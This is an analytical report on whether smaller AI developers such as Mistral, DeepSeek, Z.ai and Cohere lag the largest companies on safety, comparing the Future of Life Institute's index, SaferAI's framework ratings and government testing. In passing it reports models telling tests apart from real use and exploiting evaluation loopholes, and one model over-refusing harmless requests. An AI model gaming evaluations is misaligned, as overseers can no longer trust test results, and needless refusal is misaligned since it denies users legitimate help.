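# Do Smaller AI Developers Lag the Largest Companies on Safety? The Evidence from Ratings, Trackers and Government Testing

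## What counts as a smaller developer, and what it would mean to lag

General-purpose AI models can perform a wide variety of tasks, from answering questions to writing software. A few very large companies train the most capable ones. Smaller companies, among them Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and DeepSeek in China, also train their own. Several outside bodies now grade, track or test how these companies handle severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's network. Whether the smaller developers lag the largest on safety depends on how one sorts the companies, what those bodies can see, and what "lag" means.

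The answer matters to governments because some of them already write size into law. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and follow a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. If smaller developers take the same care without the duty, exempting them does little harm and spares them paperwork. If they don't, the law misses the companies that most need it. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes officials as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early entrenches ineffective rules, while waiting for firm data leaves the public exposed.

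A hospital or bank that buys a model from a smaller developer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It has to decide whether a developer with no safety policy also lacks precautions. The decision matters more for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the developer no longer controls how people use a model after they download it.

### Frontier models, safety frameworks and the testing bodies

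A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments, in which 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish policies on severe risks. The commitments cover only frontier models, which the signatories defined more narrowly as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", according to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the text held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Read literally, this excludes most of what smaller companies release, so a signatory such as Mistral could have argued that it had to do very little. Cohere evidently didn't read the commitments that way, since it published a policy.

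The looser definition fits recent measurements better. The British government's AI Security Institute used cyber tasks to compare open-weight models with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. It found that two open models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The result may not carry over to biology or to long autonomous projects, but a model half a year behind the best is hard to describe as far from the frontier.

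The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if they cross set thresholds. The company first names the abilities it considers dangerous. In the version of its policy that METR examined in 2025, for example, Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company then tests its models for such abilities, typically before release, and commits to countermeasures if a model reaches a threshold. These include tighter security around the model's weights (its trained parameters, which a thief could copy), limits on use and, as a last resort, a halt. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a first company piloted it that September.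 Every signatory in Seoul made the same promises, including not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. The commitments are therefore a useful common standard for companies of very different sizes.

Two government bodies test models directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models for demonstrable national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It recently took a new name, which is also the title of a page from its parent agency, NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most documents about its work use the old one. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is meant to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026, when the new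 prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished its parent department, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported. Both bodies do pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release, and they need the developer's cooperation to do it.

### Sorting the companies

Size labels for AI companies are inconsistent. *AI Seoul Summit*, Infosecurity Magazine's account of the signing, placed Anthropic and OpenAI alongside Amazon and Microsoft among "some of the biggest US tech giants". Others call Anthropic and OpenAI start-ups. Either label would distort a comparison by size, so the two companies form a separate group here.

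| Group | Companies | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Technology giants | Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Alibaba | Large established companies with an AI laboratory inside them |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | Younger companies whose main business is frontier models |
| Borderline case | xAI | Young, but richly funded |
| Smaller developers | Mistral, Cohere, Magic, DeepSeek, Z.ai and others like them | They train their own general-purpose models and belong to none of the groups above |
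| In-between cases | Naver, G42, Technology Innovation Institute | Neither start-ups nor giants |

"The largest companies" means the giants together with OpenAI and Anthropic. IBM and Samsung Electronics, which both signed in Seoul, also count as giants. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed under its former name, Zhipu AI. Magic is an American company that builds coding models.

Other AI developers measure their models against those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic and Magic were both grouped as start-ups, the group's average would describe neither company. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also called SpaceXAI since 2026, is harder to place. It is young, like the smaller developers, but has far more money. Each group has so few companies that adding xAI would noticeably change the group's average, so xAI's results are best read separately.

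Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are hard to classify for a different reason. Naver is a large Korean internet company with an established business behind its AI work, though it is smaller than Google. G42 is a large technology group in Abu Dhabi, and the Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, is a state-backed research body known for its Falcon models. The usual reasons to expect small companies to skimp on safety are that they have few staff and must ship a product before the money runs out, and neither applies very well to these three. But they are not frontier companies in the way that Google and OpenAI are, so grouping them with the largest developers would be as misleading as grouping them with the small ones.

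How the in-between companies are classified can change the results. Of the 16 original Seoul signatories, six are giants if IBM and Samsung count, two are OpenAI and Anthropic, and one is xAI. Four are smaller developers: Cohere, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the American start-up Inflection AI. The other three are the in-between cases. Counting them as smaller developers raises that group from four to seven, so their behaviour alone can greatly change a percentage calculated for "smaller signatories". Where it does, it is best to give the figure both with and without them.

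Size is also correlated with nationality. All of the largest companies in the table except Alibaba are American, but Magic is the only American company among the five named smaller developers. A gap between the groups could therefore reflect what Chinese, French or American regulators and customers expect, and have little to do with headcount or revenue.

### What outsiders can see

Raters and researchers work mostly from published policies, reported tests, survey answers and the models' behaviour. None of these shows directly what happens inside a company.

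Policies are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the evidence that companies control most. The Seoul signatories promised public transparency about how they implement their commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. The exception is reasonable, since some details could help people steal model weights, but in practice each company judges for itself where it applies. A policy with little detail may therefore reflect weak safety practice or legal caution. A detailed policy may not match what the company does. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel convened by the US non-profit graded nine developers, reported that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation.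 It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". These are rich companies, so the reason to discount stated commitments is not limited to small developers.

Reported tests are firmer evidence, but much government testing is not made public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave its staff versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do without them. The public is seeing less of this work. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, described a centre that had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.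 Members of Congress had begun asking in August why the reports had stopped.

UK testing is also only partly public. A minister confirmed in October that UK AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. So the lack of a published result for a company is weak evidence that no government has tested its models.

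Surveys fill some of the gaps in public documents. The Future of Life Institute, for example, asked companies about topics such as whistleblower protections and outside evaluations. But the answers are self-reported, and a long questionnaire is presumably easier to complete for a firm with a policy department than for one with a few dozen engineers.

Model behaviour is the evidence that depends least on what a company chooses to say. Researchers can put the same requests to every model and compare the responses, and they can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released it openly in June 2026. However, an open-weight model running on a tester's own machine lacks the filters and monitoring that a company can add to a hosted service, so a comparison with a closed model may not be like for like. Models have also become more likely to distinguish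 test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to Bengio and colleagues, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

Outsiders rarely learn about the rest, such as whether staff followed the written procedure when a launch date was close, whether a junior researcher's objection could delay a release, or how hard it would be to steal the weights. These may be the things that matter most, and a company could well be better or worse on all of them than its paperwork suggests.

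### Three explanations for a gap

Lower marks for smaller developers would not be enough to show that they lag, because the marks could have at least three explanations, each with different consequences for anyone writing rules.

In the most familiar sense of lagging, smaller developers want roughly the same things as the largest but have fewer people and less money, so they take each precaution later. If they lag in this sense, they should score lower on nearly all the same measures, and each company's scores should rise as it grows. The gap could also close because the largest companies do less, which would not mean that smaller ones had caught up. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach dangerous capabilities.

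A developer with weaker models can reasonably take lighter precautions. If its models and precautions both trail the frontier by about six months, its precautions are keeping pace with its risks. The worrying case is a developer whose precautions trail by much more than its models do. Raters generally do not adjust for how capable a developer's models are. The Future of Life Institute's panel, for example, grades against absolute standards, so either developer could receive a low grade.

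Smaller developers might instead differ in kind, selling other products to other customers and worrying about other harms. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, wrote a framework that focuses on malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code, while most of the large companies write about weapons and automated AI research. If this explanation is right, smaller developers should score lower than large ones on some measures and the same or higher on others, and growth should not make them more alike. The difference need not follow size, though. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* groups Cohere with NVIDIA, one of the largest companies in the world, because both emphasise risks in particular domains, and pairs Magic with xAI because both rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. A pattern like that would suggest that the line of business causes the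 difference.

The remaining possibility is that the gap comes largely from measurement. Raters who work from documents reward companies that publish them. Raters also choose which companies to rate, which can cause selection bias if those companies differ systematically from the ones left out. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers nine developers, three of them smaller in the sense used above: DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai. It omits Cohere and Magic. Three companies are too few to support conclusions about the whole class, and it isn't obvious whether the omissions widen or narrow the gap. If measurement is the cause, the gap should shrink when one compares companies that disclose similar amounts, looks at model behaviour instead of documents, or widens the sample.

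It is fair to allow for differences in disclosure when comparing companies, but this last explanation can excuse secrecy too easily. The Seoul signatories promised disclosure, so a signatory that fails to publish breaks a safety promise, whatever good work it does in private. Customers and governments also can't rely on precautions they can't check.

More than one explanation may be true, perhaps for different companies. The best way to tell lag from a difference in kind would be to see whether smaller developers catch up over time, but little time has passed. The Future of Life Institute published its first index in November 2024 and its latest in July 2026, and the number of companies it rated rose from six to nine in between.

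## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades from A+ to F. The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition, Summer 2026, in July, and its home page still listed that edition as current at the start of December 2026.

Smaller developers score poorly on the AI Safety Index. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged 0.56 points on a scale where an F is worth 0 and an A+ is worth 4.3. Five of the largest companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba's cloud division) averaged 1.83, which is a C-. xAI, which is on the borderline between the two groups, got 0.65. The gap of almost 1.3 points is big, but the reviewers had far less material on the three smaller companies, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how the grades are assigned.

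### How the institute turns evidence into a grade

Staff at the Future of Life Institute start from a list of indicators, each a particular thing to find out about a company. The Summer 2026 edition has 37. The staff kept 35 from the previous edition, added two, and sorted them all into six domains:

- Risk assessment (six indicators) covers the tests that a company ran on its current flagship model, and whether outsiders took part.
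- Current harms (nine) covers results on public safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, known incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (four) covers the quality of the company's published framework.
- Existential safety (four) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
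- Information sharing (ten) covers what the company publishes, which voluntary pledges it signed and how it lobbies.

The staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: research papers, policies, press reports, benchmark scores and system cards (the technical documents that companies release with a model). On 20 April they e-mailed every company a survey of 35 questions. Sixteen were about whistleblowing, and most of the others were about outside testing, the company's own use of its models and its safety teams.

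All this evidence goes into grading sheets, which show the companies side by side under each indicator. Because Chinese companies answer to regulators and state standards more than to public pledges, every sheet also summarises the relevant Chinese rules. The sheets also refer to European and US state law.

Seven outside experts read the sheets and assign the grades. They include the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Sharon Li of Wisconsin, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at Oxford. Not every reviewer grades every domain. They grade against absolute standards, with no allowance for a company's size or home country. In risk assessment, for instance, an A means state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, while an F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm. Because the F combines these two criteria, a company that publishes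 nothing can get one without anyone having shown that its model is dangerous.

Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages their grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score, so each domain counts for a sixth of the total however many indicators it contains. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted all indicators in a domain equally, whistleblowing would make up 12.5 per cent of a company's overall score, and the four safety benchmarks under current harms about 7 per cent. The true shares may be quite different, and outsiders cannot calculate them because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

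That weighting probably doesn't help small companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Meta and Google DeepMind earned some credit because they described their policies in the survey or already had related systems, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Large employers tend to have these systems for reasons unrelated to AI.

The letter grades also need careful reading, because the institute seems to round down when it converts scores into letters. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the institute's table, although a C+ starts at 2.3. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported a C, but the text of the institute's own report gives a C+. Rounding down loses the most information at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, about twice the width of any other band. Mistral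 got five Fs and a D-, which average 0.12 when converted back into numbers, but its overall score is 0.33. Some reviewers must therefore have given it better than an F in domains where its average grade was still an F.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Group | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
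| Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Giant | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | Giant | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Smaller | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Giant | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | Borderline | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
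| DeepSeek | Smaller | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Smaller | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute ranked Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. The AFP wire story that NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reversed the two, and many newspaper readers will have seen that order.

The three smaller developers all failed risk assessment, existential safety and governance. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the gap between their average and that of the five largest companies is widest in governance, at about 1.7 points, followed by safety frameworks and risk assessment, both at a little over 1.6. The gap is 1.4 in information sharing and about 1.0 in current harms. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but their order is informative.

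The gap is narrowest in existential safety, at about 0.7, although every smaller developer failed that domain. Meta, Alibaba and xAI also failed it, and no company scored above a D+. The panel found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit safety strategy, but gave them higher marks for their research record and support for outside researchers. Because almost every company failed, this domain arguably provides little evidence about smaller developers in particular.

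The grades don't follow company size as closely as the group averages suggest. Alibaba is a technology giant and Z.ai is not, but they received the same grades in every domain except governance, and Alibaba's overall score is 0.01 lower. Without Alibaba, the average for the largest companies would be 2.07 instead of 1.83.

### Blank entries in risk assessment

The grading sheet for risk assessment shows why three companies could fail it outright. It covers five kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) and manipulation. The staff found no published evaluation in any of the five for DeepSeek's V4 or Mistral's Large 3. They also found no published information on any attempt to draw out the models' hidden abilities or on testing by outsiders before release, and no public programme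 that rewards people for reporting flaws.

Z.ai's column is slightly fuller. The staff recorded that the company had released the same version of GLM-5 that it had evaluated, but they found no details of the evaluation. They also noted a score of 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software, and remarked that the score had nothing to do with risk assessment. The entry on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine pieces of work on biological and chemical risk alone, including evaluations by CAISI and by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

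Alibaba's column is as empty as Mistral's. A shortage of money can't explain Alibaba's blanks, so it may not fully explain Mistral's or DeepSeek's either. The largest companies have blanks too. The staff found no company among the nine that had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations or run a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people do harm.

An empty entry means that the staff found nothing published. DeepSeek may run tests it doesn't publish, and the institute concedes that relying on public information makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Still, all three smaller developers release the weights of their frontier models and can't recall them later, which makes it more important to test first and share the results. An F seems fair for a company that releases its weights and publishes no such tests, even if it has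 tested in private.

The governance grades are harder to defend. Reviewers mostly lacked evidence on the smaller developers and disagreed about how to treat that gap. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at the three companies. Several of the higher scorers had documented failures. For example, reviewers cited Meta's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement against critics but still gave it a D+, while Mistral, with no record, got an F. A company with a written policy and a bad track record can thus score higher than one with no policy and no record, and it isn't obvious that an employee with a safety concern would be better off at Meta than at Mistral.

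### Current harms, where smaller developers do best

Z.ai received a C- for current harms, a full grade point above Meta's D-, and xAI received an F. This domain depends least on what companies write about themselves, because four of its nine indicators are scores on public benchmarks that outsiders run.

Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, including resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) and social bias. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses requests that it ought to refuse, across 5,694 prompts. TrustLLM scores six qualities, among them truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, averages six tests of honesty, resistance to manipulation and similar traits, and on its scale lower is better. The Future of Life Institute recorded these results in May 2026:

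| Model (developer) | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
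| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Z.ai and DeepSeek are close to the larger companies here. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 has the best AIR-Bench score, and DeepSeek's model is level with Google's on two of the four benchmarks. Mistral comes last on all four, and scores 0.40 on AIR-Bench, where the next lowest score is 0.77.

Some of the scores behind these averages are questionable. Gemini scored exactly zero on HELM Safety's test of social bias. Its published average of 0.87 is possible only if that zero is excluded, so the benchmark's maintainers presumably treated it as a failed run. Mistral scored 0.14 on the same test, and that score counts toward its average. The test marks answers by exact match, so a model could fail by giving the right answers in the wrong format. Without the bias test, Mistral's average would rise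 to about 0.8, and Z.ai's model would come last among the eight. Mistral would still do poorly on AIR-Bench and on HELM Safety's jailbreak test, where its 0.47 was the lowest score.

Z.ai's strong AIR-Bench result may be partly due to excessive caution, since a model that refuses nearly everything does well on a test of refusals. GLM 5.1 scored only 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model can be helpful and harmless at once, and no other model scored below 0.75. But this caution doesn't extend to the most dangerous subjects. On the Center for AI Safety's test of whether models refuse hazardous expert-level virology questions, GLM 5.1 scored 98.4, where 100 is the worst possible result. DeepSeek and Mistral both scored 100. Google and Alibaba, both giants, scored 99.5, about as bad as Z.ai and the other two smaller developers. OpenAI scored 84, xAI 43.9 and Anthropic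 42.3.

The comparison with Meta is weaker than it looks, because all four benchmarks lacked results for its new model, Muse Spark. Reviewers graded Meta on the remaining indicators, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury verdict. xAI received an F in large part because of reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of real people, including minors. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots.

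The institute's summary of the current harms domain mentioned no comparable incident at the three smaller developers. They may have been more careful, but a product with many millions of users will also produce more incidents than one with few, however careful its maker is, and the index doesn't adjust for that. This is probably the only domain in which being small helps.

How a company releases its models also affects its score in this domain. One indicator covers whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new data. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral do nothing to prevent this, since they publish the full weights of their frontier models without tamper-resistant protection. The other six companies keep their frontier models' weights private. Under the privacy indicator, by contrast, developers get credit if customers can run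 their powerful models on their own machines. Mistral told AFP that the institute's framework didn't suit its approach to developing models.

Regulation also affects the grades. China requires labels on AI-generated content, so the institute's staff credited Z.ai and DeepSeek with watermarking. They found none at Mistral. In its advice to each of the three Chinese companies, the institute said their ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own safety leadership. That could help explain why Z.ai and Alibaba have nearly identical grades despite being so different in size.

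### The gap since Winter 2025

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), came out in December 2025 and graded eight companies, all of which are still in the index. Cumming (2025) announced in the press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that the top performers were widening their lead. The grades from that edition can be compared with the current ones to see what has changed since.

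| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 | No |
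| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | n/a | No |

The gap between the smaller and largest companies widened from 0.76 to 1.15 across the same seven companies. The five largest averaged 1.83 in both editions because Meta's gain cancelled the other four companies' losses, while the average for Z.ai and DeepSeek fell from 1.07 to 0.68. Adding Mistral, which joined the index in 2026, brings the gap to 1.27, but that increase comes from a change in the sample and shouldn't count as a trend.

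The three leaders' scores all fell slightly, and the gap between third and fourth place shrank from 0.91 to 0.69. In December 2025, Z.ai, a smaller company, had scored higher than two of the largest, Meta and Alibaba. The smaller companies' scores also fell, and DeepSeek accounted for most of that drop.

DeepSeek went from a D to an F in both risk assessment and governance. It also dropped from C- to D- in information sharing and from D+ to D- in current harms. Z.ai's grades fell by almost the same amount in risk assessment and governance, but its current harms grade rose from D to C-.

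The reviewers may have changed as much as the companies did. Six of the eight companies lost marks in risk assessment, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both fell from a B to a C+. Trager was new to the panel, and the institute had added two indicators to current harms. But DeepSeek lost 0.55, which takes lower marks from several reviewers in several domains. If one of four reviewers lowers a domain mark from D to F, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba is smaller than the effect of that one changed mark.

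To widen the gap, a harsher panel would also have to have marked some companies down more than others. That could happen in governance if reviewers became less willing to give the benefit of the doubt to companies with no documentation. Z.ai, DeepSeek and xAI all fell from D to F in that category, and nobody reported a whistleblower scandal at Z.ai or DeepSeek that would explain the drop.

### Whether answering the survey pays

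The four companies that didn't answer the 2026 survey are the bottom four in the index. Mistral was one of them, although the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that staff had contacted the company "many, many times". The pattern raises the suspicion that companies lose marks for not responding to the institute.

Completing the survey directly raises a company's score, but only slightly. One of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain records whether the company completed it. If the indicators in that domain have equal weight, going from the worst mark to an A on this one would add about 0.07 to the company's overall score. That would put Alibaba above Z.ai, but it wouldn't move Mistral, DeepSeek or xAI up a place.

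The indirect effect could be larger, because survey answers supply information missing from public documents, especially on whistleblowing. xAI is a good test because it answered in 2025 but not in 2026. Its score fell by 0.52, mostly from lower grades in governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D), the two domains where missing answers should lower scores most.

DeepSeek's decline weakens this explanation. Cumming reported that five companies took part in the Winter 2025 survey, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. In 2026 the institute named only xAI as having stopped answering, which suggests that DeepSeek and Alibaba hadn't answered before. Yet DeepSeek lost as much as xAI in governance and in information sharing, and slightly more overall. If DeepSeek hadn't answered before, a decision to stop can't explain its decline, and the same cause may have lowered xAI's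 scores.

Meta and Z.ai both answered the survey in 2026. Four of the five respondents to the earlier survey were other companies, so at least one of these two was new. If it was Meta, its score rose by 0.22 in the edition when it began answering, and if it was Z.ai, its score fell by 0.24.

Meta also had other reasons to rise. It published a fuller safety framework and a long safety report on Muse Spark. The report describes tests by outside groups, including Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Reviewers also noticed a change in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle.

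Answering candidly doesn't always raise a company's grade. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no external testing before releasing its model, and DeepSeek didn't answer the question, but both got an F in risk assessment.

The most likely explanation for the bottom four is that companies with safety work to show are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. Non-response would then be mainly a sign of little safety work, or of indifference to outside scrutiny, and only a minor cause of low scores. Nine companies and two editions are too few to prove this, but correcting for the survey would not close a gap of more than a point.

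Other items in information sharing are more open to objection. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another is whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Reviewers described Mistral as the most dismissive of the nine companies about frontier risk, and it loses marks for its leaders' opinions as well as for its missing tests. Those opinions may well affect how carefully it works, but a company could disagree with the institute about superintelligence and still test its models thoroughly.

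### Evidence shared with SaferAI

The Future of Life Institute took the four indicators in its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, a research non-profit that publishes ratings of the same companies' frameworks. The indicators cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and sets thresholds, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. SaferAI also gave the institute its underlying evidence, but the institute's own panel did the grading.

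For existential safety, the staff also started from existing work, a tracker of companies' safety work called AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman. He last updated it in September 2025, so they added later research, and they also covered the companies he had left out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, supported the research on whistleblowing policies. Such borrowing is sensible because it saves several small organisations from reading the same documents, but an omission in the borrowed material passes into the index unless somebody on the staff or the panel notices it.

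The lowest grades for safety frameworks are unlikely to be wrong. According to the institute, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published a framework, which is easy to check. Their only marks were for signing voluntary commitments and, in the case of Z.ai and Alibaba, for having dedicated safety teams. Leaving out this domain also barely changes the overall gap. When the letter grades are converted to points, the five largest companies lead the three smaller ones by about 1.36 points across all six domains and by 1.30 without safety frameworks.

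The overlap limits how far one rating can confirm the other. If SaferAI and the institute's panel both rate a company's framework poorly, two groups have reached similar conclusions from the same criteria and largely the same evidence. Their agreement helps check the graders' judgement, but it doesn't show whether the criteria suit a smaller developer or whether SaferAI's researchers missed something the company had published.

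## SaferAI's ratings of published safety frameworks

SaferAI, the non-profit whose criteria the Future of Life Institute borrowed, rates only companies that have published a safety framework. This excludes all three smaller developers in the institute's index, but SaferAI rates two others, Cohere and Magic. Cohere scored 8 per cent, the lowest of the twelve companies, and Magic scored 11 per cent. The five technology giants in the sample averaged 18.6 per cent, and OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 33.5 per cent.

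No smaller developer appears in both ratings, so SaferAI's scores can't confirm the institute's grades for Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. They do add two smaller developers to the three the institute graded.

SaferAI first released these scores in December 2025, and they describe the frameworks as they stood that year. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, after several of the largest companies had rewritten their frameworks.

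### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It groups them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Risk identification covers how a company decides which dangers to consider, including whether it looks for new ones and works out how each could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers whether the company states how much risk it will accept and chooses measurable signs that a model is approaching that level and that the company's precautions are working. Risk treatment covers the precautions, such as information security, safeguards against misuse and monitoring after release. Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the company tells the public.

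Every criterion has a checklist. For example, one criterion concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. To meet it, a company has to set a tolerance for each kind of danger. The tolerance can be a number, such as the economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons, or a description in words, such as a scenario.

The researchers then give the framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. Zero means the company didn't mention the subject, 10 that it barely acknowledged it, and 50 that it described a structured approach with important gaps. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it. Some criteria offer two ways to get full marks. For example, a company that does little evaluation of its own can get them by commissioning thorough evaluations from outsiders.

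One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. They read over 100 pages of frameworks and published over 100,000 words explaining their scores, so a company that disagrees can see which passage lowered its score.

SaferAI set a deliberately high standard. No company scored above 50 per cent in any dimension, and the median overall score was 18 per cent. SaferAI concedes that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. Cohere's 8 per cent is therefore more informative as a comparison with other companies than as an absolute mark. SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median and nearly seven times Cohere's score.

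### Cohere's excluded risks

To score well on one of the risk identification criteria, a company must document any risk it leaves out and justify the omission. Calculated from the July 2025 weights reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2025), this criterion was worth 5 per cent of the overall score, about three times the average criterion's weight. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed between rounds, so the weight should still apply.

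Cohere did give a reason for excluding radiological and nuclear risks, along with models that act autonomously or replicate themselves. It argued that studies of how likely these abilities are to emerge and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency" and often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about.

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent on this criterion, so Cohere, Magic and Meta scored 10 per cent or less. Meta published its general tests for including a risk but didn't explain why the excluded risks failed them. Anthropic had scored only 10 per cent in July 2025.

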